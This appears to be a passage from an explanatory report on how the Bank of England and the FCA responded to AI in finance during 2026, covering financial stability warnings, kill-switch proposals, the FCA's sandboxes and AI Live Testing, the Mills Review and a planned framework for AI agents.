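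Debt has grown quickly since then. The Bank expects bond issuance by the largest technology companies to more than double to over $305bn in 2026, about 8 per cent of all issuance by companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026) reported that Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, said in November that AI investment could threaten stability if returns disappoint or public trust weakens. There are also risks if AI succeeds. In March the FPC noted that private lenders had large exposures to software companies that might lose business to AI.

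None of this supports restricting how banks use AI. The traditional remedies for a possible bubble apply, which are to ensure that lenders have enough capital and know what they are exposed to.

### How the FPC's judgement changed during 2026

At its March meeting, whose record came out in April, the FPC checked the latest evidence against all four channels. It found "little evidence" that firms were using advanced AI for core decisions such as lending, underwriting or trading. The Bank of England said one important reason was that firms thought such systems too hard to interpret and predict for the gains to be worth the risk. The finding is reassuring only about 2026, because better models could change the firms' calculation quickly and all at once. The FPC also noted that a firm deploying agents may not bear the full cost of extra payment fraud or sharper market swings, so a decision that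 is sensible for the firm may harm the financial system. It asked the Bank and the FCA for more work on agents in payments and markets.

At Sintra, Breeden went further. "Our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents," she said, adding that having a person check everything an agent did was unlikely to be realistic. She suggested that agents' objectives might include public policy goals, and that markets might need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop trading if faulty AI caused a meltdown. Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, saw a potential shift away from the Bank's long-held view that existing rules were enough. A market-wide halt works whether people or machines are selling, but it would be harder to arrange for gilts, which trade largely through dealers and not on one central exchange.

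The July report put cyber risk first. It found that trading firms were using more autonomous AI mainly for research, coding and surveillance. Bank staff had begun detailed studies of payments and trading.

In late August, Bailey told the G20 group of large economies that the risks of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*). By the end of September, the FPC was warning that AI was increasing risks to financial stability and making them more intertwined. Bailey called for a kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*) and wanted governments to test frontier models more before release (Lyon, 2026, *Bailey calls for greater AI testing as risks to economy rise*). The Bank cannot order such tests itself because its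 powers cover financial firms and designated suppliers.

The FPC was more worried about the technology in the November edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026). It said that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control AI agents, individually or in groups, and that cyber and operational risks had "risen significantly". But the FPC still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions limited, according to Business Quarter's summary, and it wanted safeguards to grow along with the authority that firms give to agents. Between March and November, the FPC's view of what AI can do changed much more than its view of what financial firms were doing with it.

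The November assessment also covered customers' own AI agents. If many savers let an agent move their money to whichever bank looked safest or paid the most interest, deposits could leave a troubled bank faster than it or the regulators could respond. This could happen even if every agent did what its owner wanted. The original four channels don't cover this risk well, because they mostly concern firms' use of AI, and a bank has little control over its customers' software. Some institutions have restricted outside agents' access to accounts. It is also unsettled who should compensate a customer when an agent's transaction goes wrong.

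### The charge of "wait and see"

In January 2026, before most of these warnings, the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury of taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI in finance. The MPs called for AI-specific stress tests and for the Treasury to start designating critical suppliers. The Treasury had not yet designated any, although the regime's rules were more than a year old.

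The Bank rejected the charge in April. In reply, Breeden pointed to scenario analysis and simulations of herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). By July the Bank was also adding AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests. That month the Treasury Select Committee (2026) questioned Bailey and three other FPC members about the stability report.

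The Bank has a reasonable case for not simply adding AI to its usual stress test, in which banks estimate their losses under given economic conditions. Losses from herding depend on how firms react to one another, so estimating them requires an exercise with several rounds, in which participants learn what others have done and respond. The Bank has already run one such exercise for financial markets and is running a second on private lending. In 2025 the FPC listed an AI version only as a future possibility.

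The MPs got more of what they wanted on suppliers, since the Treasury has now designated its first four. Breeden says the Treasury also intends to consult on how payment regulation should adapt to AI agents. The Bank has clearly done more than wait on trading, but so far it has produced research and warnings and has set no new limits on what a firm may let an agent do.

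## The FCA's sandboxes, AI Lab and live testing

The Bank mostly studies AI across the financial system. The FCA also has four schemes for working with individual firms while they build and launch AI products. A start-up could move through the schemes in order as its product matured, while a large bank would probably go straight to AI Live Testing.

| Scheme | Who may enter | What they get | Real customers? | Rules relaxed? |
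|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Sandbox | Innovators with an early proof of concept | Datasets and computing | No | No |
| Supercharged Sandbox | Firms experimenting with AI | More powerful computing, synthetic data, technical support | No | No |
| Regulatory Sandbox | Firms ready to try a new product, including some that still need authorisation | Advice from the FCA and, if needed, a restricted authorisation | Yes, in limited numbers | Sometimes |
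| AI Live Testing | Firms about to launch an AI system, already authorised if the law requires it | Regulatory and technical advice | Yes | Possibly |

### From synthetic data to real customers

The FCA piloted the Digital Sandbox with the City of London Corporation from 2020 and made it permanent in 2023. It suits, for example, a small company that wants to develop a fraud detector but can't get account records from a bank. The Supercharged Sandbox, which the FCA announced with the chipmaker Nvidia in 2025, adds computing power, richer datasets and more tools for testing AI. The sandboxes' synthetic data imitate the patterns in real records without describing real people, so a failed experiment harms nobody. But a detector that does well on synthetic data has been tested only on the kinds of fraud that the data's designers thought to include.

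The Regulatory Sandbox opened in 2016. It lets firms test new financial products of any kind, with or without AI, under the FCA's supervision before full launch. The FCA can give a new company a restricted authorisation that covers only the test, tell a firm how a rule applies to its product, or waive or modify one of its own rules. It can't waive an Act of Parliament, so the high-street bank with the biased credit model would still have the same duties under the Equality Act in the sandbox.

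The AI Lab, which dates from October 2024 according to Addleshaw Goddard, brings together the FCA's AI services. It includes the Supercharged Sandbox, AI Live Testing and AI Spotlight, which showcases firms' experiments, according to FOW (2026). The FCA has also held an AI "sprint", a short event where firms and other experts discussed how existing rules apply to AI, and has added an Agentic Academy, according to Charltons Quantum. The Regulatory Sandbox is older than the Lab and separate from it.

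### What firms wanted from AI Live Testing

The FCA published its *Proposal for AI Live Testing* in April 2025. It wanted to help firms take AI from proof of concept to launch, and to learn how to show that an advanced model produces good outcomes. It listed questions it could not yet answer, such as how to measure a model's robustness, how much bias a firm should remove for a given use, and what to do with a model whose output nobody can explain.

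The FCA's proposal for live testing received 67 responses, only 15 of them from firms the FCA regulates. The rest came from consultancies, AI companies, universities, trade associations, civil society groups and others, according to the FCA's summary, *FS25/5* (2025). Support was strong, but many of the supporters sell AI or services for testing it. One was Advai, a London company that tests AI systems and is now the FCA's technical partner for the scheme.

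Respondents described AI tools that worked in trials but never reached customers, partly because firms did not know what the regulator would accept. They asked whether 90 per cent accuracy is good enough for a predictive model or whether it needs 95. The difference is 5,000 mistakes in every 100,000 decisions. They also asked whether AI should match the people it replaces or do much better. A few said that senior managers held back because they did not know what would count as "reasonable steps" to prevent a breach involving AI.

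Another worry was that some vendors would not disclose how their models worked or what biases the models had. Some respondents said firms therefore tended to rely on models they had built themselves. That is hard to reconcile with the 2026 survey, in which vendors supplied more than half of high-materiality systems.

A few firms wanted a safe harbour that would give firms proportionate treatment if they disclosed failures during testing. Respondents also wanted the FCA to keep the scheme separate from its ordinary supervision. The FCA published these requests without taking a position on them, and the scheme's terms guarantee neither.

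### How the scheme works

The FCA's *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference* require an applicant to have a well-developed AI system that matters to financial services, to have completed some tests and to plan to launch within a few months. The system should also further one of the FCA's objectives and have the potential to contribute to economic growth. Uses such as marketing or human resources may not qualify.

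Participation has three phases. In discovery, the firm, the FCA and Advai discuss what the system is for, how it works and what could go wrong. In framework validation, they examine whether the firm's tests and safeguards address those risks. In the third phase, the firm runs the system with real customers and monitors it, and all three parties assess the results. The FCA may consider individual guidance or a waiver where a rule causes difficulty, though it mentioned no waivers when it announced the two groups of firms.

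Towers (2026), the FCA's head of advanced analytics, explains in *AI Live Testing* that the FCA tests the whole system and not just the underlying model because the risks depend on how a firm uses the model. The same language model could power a chatbot that only explains savings accounts and an agent that moves money between them, and the same mistake could do far more damage when the agent makes it. Testing the system also helps when a vendor keeps its model secret, because the firm can still examine the output. But the firm will learn much less about how the model would behave in situations that didn't arise during the test.

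The first group began live testing in October 2025. The FCA (2025) named seven firms: Gain Credit, Homeprotect, Monzo, NatWest, Santander, Scottish Widows and Snorkl. Their uses of AI included debt resolution, financial advice, complaints handling and help with spending and saving.

A second group of eight began in April 2026: Aereve, Barclays, Coadjute, Experian, GoCardless, Palindrome, UBS and Lloyds Banking Group (through Scottish Widows). Some were working on payments by AI agents, credit score insights or checks for money laundering, according to the FCA (2026). Scottish Widows took part in both groups, so the 15 places went to 14 firms.

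The FCA originally expected to publish its evaluation at the end of 2026. It now plans to finish testing by the end of the year and publish in the first quarter of 2027.

### An investment tool from entry to exit

One use in the second group is AI-enabled "targeted support" for investments. Targeted support lets a firm make a recommendation to a group of customers with similar characteristics, without assessing each person's circumstances as a full adviser would. The following example is invented but follows the scheme's terms.

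A savings company wants an AI system to find customers who hold a lot of cash and suggest a low-cost investment fund. Before applying for live testing, it obtains permission to offer targeted support and tries the system on old customer records. During the discovery stage, the company, the FCA and Advai identify three main risks. The system might put customers in the wrong group, for example by including someone who needs the money for a house deposit next spring. Its chatbot might go beyond suggestions meant for a group and give personal advice, which has stricter rules. Customers might also misunderstand the risk of losing money.

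During framework validation, they agree how to measure each risk. Trained staff will check a random sample of the system's groupings and conversations without seeing its explanations. The company will also ask customers a few questions to see whether they understood the suggestion. It will compare results for older customers, vulnerable customers and everyone else, and will pause the system if staff judge more than 1 per cent of suggestions to be wrong.

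The company then offers the service to 5,000 customers for six months. It would learn a lot more if it chose them at random and compared their complaints, withdrawals and understanding with those of a similar group using its existing service. The terms don't require a comparison group, but without one the company would struggle to tell whether a rise in complaints was due to the service or to a fall in share prices.

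At the end of the test, the firm, the FCA and Advai assess the results. The firm receives no certificate. It decides whether to expand the service and remains responsible for it. The FCA learns which checks caught problems and whether firms need clearer guidance on the boundary between targeted support and personal advice.

A test of this size would reveal common errors quickly but could easily miss rare ones. If the system seriously misled one customer in 10,000, there would be a 61 per cent chance that none of the 5,000 was affected. Even if the company found no serious cases, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 6 in 10,000, or 600 people if it later offered the service to a million. Six months is too short to tell whether people are better off for having invested, since that depends on markets over many years.

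### Evidence from the 2016 sandbox

The best-known study of the Regulatory Sandbox is *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024) by Giulio Cornelli, Sebastian Doerr and colleagues. The FCA admitted firms in batches, so the economists could compare the capital firms raised after entering with that raised over the same period by firms that had not entered. Entry increased the capital raised by about 15 per cent and the probability of raising any by about 50 per cent. Firms that entered were also more likely to survive and to obtain patents.

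The batches make this more convincing than a simple before-and-after comparison, since a boom in fintech investment would have helped firms both inside and outside the sandbox. But the FCA did not admit firms at random. If it was good at spotting companies about to do well, part of the effect would come from its choice of firms.

The study is good evidence that the sandbox helped start-ups raise money, but much weaker evidence that it made their products safer, because investors want a return and a loan that many borrowers later regret can be very profitable. Some investors might also read a place in the sandbox as official approval, in which case even a harmful product could attract more funding. To measure safety, researchers would need to compare complaints, losses and compensation among customers of sandbox firms with those among customers of similar firms outside it. The findings also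 apply poorly to AI Live Testing, because Barclays and UBS don't need help finding investors.

The other evidence is weaker. Applications to the Regulatory Sandbox and Innovation Pathways, an FCA advice service, rose by 49 per cent in a year, which shows only that firms want the help. The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) partly credited the FCA's schemes for British banks' lead over European rivals in trialling customer-facing agents. That is plausible, but the EU's AI Act was also creating uncertainty for those rivals, and faster adoption is a benefit only if the products are good.

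### Selection, endorsement and growth

The FCA chooses which firms join the scheme, so it will tend to see AI at its best. It received 52 applications for the first group, according to its reply to a freedom of information request, and accepted about one in seven. Compliance technology accounted for 17 of the applications and consumer investments for 14. Firms with the weakest controls also had good reason not to apply, because they knew the regulator would look closely at their systems.

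The FCA says its selection panel looks for a mix of large and small firms that broadly represents the market. That helps with variety, but 14 firms can't represent an industry of tens of thousands, and the panel can choose only from firms that applied. The scheme can reveal problems that even well-prepared firms have, but not how common those problems are at other firms.

Customers and investors might also take participation as an endorsement. Under the terms, AI Live Testing does not cover auditing, technical certification or compliance with other frameworks. The FCA was less careful in its publicity, heading its first announcement "FCA helps firms to test AI safely". A bank could truthfully advertise that it had tested its chatbot with the regulator, and few customers would read the terms.

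Critics can also object that the FCA is promoting the use of AI while policing it. The FCA is supposed to protect consumers, but its proposal also aims to give firms "the confidence and certainty to invest in AI systems". The FCA responds that growth and competitiveness are a secondary objective, and that good rules should help useful products reach customers sooner. This is reasonable up to a point, because a product can't help anyone if it never launches, and the FCA would understand AI less well if it only read about it after something went wrong.

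The conflict matters most in the evaluation, because the FCA designed the scheme, chose the firms and will judge whether it succeeded. The FCA has said that whether the scheme becomes permanent will depend on that evaluation and on industry feedback. An outside evaluator with access to customers' outcomes would be more convincing. Failing that, the FCA could publish how many systems firms changed, paused or abandoned because of the tests, and a report that included several failures would be more reassuring than one with none.

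### The Mills Review

In January 2026 the FCA launched a review of how AI could change retail finance by 2030 and beyond, under Sheldon Mills. It published his report on 6 July, according to the law firm note Freshfields' *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026). Mills (2026), in *AI and the future of retail financial services*, drew on 140 written submissions and found the existing framework sound. He made seven recommendations, which the FCA's board and executives are free to reject:

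- Review how people use general-purpose chatbots for their finances, within three to six months, and decide whether the boundary of regulation should move.
- Coordinate better with other authorities in Britain and abroad, including on a shared plan for AI incidents that affect many firms.
- Monitor the shift towards more autonomous AI, and clarify how existing rules apply to it.
- Expand the AI Lab so that the FCA can assess models itself, without relying only on what firms and vendors tell it.
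- Set up a trusted framework for AI agents that act in financial services.
- Use AI in the FCA's own supervision, with people still making the important decisions.
- Develop a public-interest service that uses AI to improve people's ability to manage their money.

Using AI in supervision could help the FCA notice harm sooner. If a widely used model changed slightly, each bank might see only a few odd results, while a regulator with data from all of them could see the pattern. The FCA would need data from firms much more often, and its own AI could raise false alarms.

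Mills wanted the larger AI Lab to inform firms and supervisors without becoming a certification body. This avoids some of the endorsement problem, but a bank that buys a model still has to work out for itself whether the model is good enough.

Industry experts broadly welcomed the review, though some stressed that regulators and firms had to be aligned (Sanders, 2026, *'An essential guiding light for firms'*). The chief executive of one advice firm saw "tangible evidence of the FCA playing catch-up" (Goodwin, 2026, *As the regulator plays catch-up, should advisers race towards AI's cutting edge?*).

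### A framework for AI agents

The FCA took up the recommendation on agents on 19 October, when Jessica Rusu gave her speech *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026). It plans a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026).

Suppose a customer asks an agent to move spare cash each month into whichever savings account pays the most. Identity concerns how her bank knows that it is dealing with an agent, and that the agent is hers and not a fraudster's. Delegated authority concerns what she has allowed the agent to do, such as move up to £500 a month until she cancels. Accountability determines whether she, the bank or the agent's developer bears the loss if the agent sends £5,000 to the wrong account. Execution covers how the agent makes the payment.

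Mills set out four ways to build such a framework. The FCA could write a protocol for firms to follow, or develop standards as part of Open Finance, its project to let customers share their financial data between firms. It could also work with international bodies, or with regulators of other industries. He preferred the Open Finance route because its standards could apply to many kinds of product, but warned that it might move more slowly than AI adoption. In that case, large technology companies could set the standards by launching popular agents first.

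The FCA's November guidance on agents deals with some of this under existing law. A technology company may need authorisation if its agent gives financial advice or makes payments, whatever the company calls itself, and banks should work out how to recognise customers' agents and check what those agents are allowed to do (Albu, 2026, *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*). Separate advice tells consumers that they can stay in control by approving each transaction or by setting limits in advance (Business Quarter, 2026, *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI*). Approving each transaction is safer in theory, but people who receive many requests may start to approve them without reading. The FCA also plans an Agentic Policy Sprint with firms, technology providers and policymakers.

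### Good and poor practice

When the FCA announced the second group of firms, it promised a report on good and poor practice later in 2026. That report was the guidance of 19 October, which met the Treasury Committee's proposed deadline and which the FCA updated on 1 December. By 30 November the FCA had also given examples of good and poor practice for AI agents and said that agents need clear limits to protect consumers (O’Hanlon (2026), in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*).

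Earlier that month the FCA (2026) had launched a platform of real-world examples of AI adoption. Respondents to the 2025 proposal had asked for case studies, and one said that examples from peers often persuade firms more than theoretical advice does. But examples may also lead firms to copy a practice that suited a different product or a much larger bank.

The FCA issued the report while the second group was still testing, months before the evaluation was due. Waiting would have left firms without help as they launched new systems, but they now have examples to follow before anyone has published evidence on how the tested systems affected customers.
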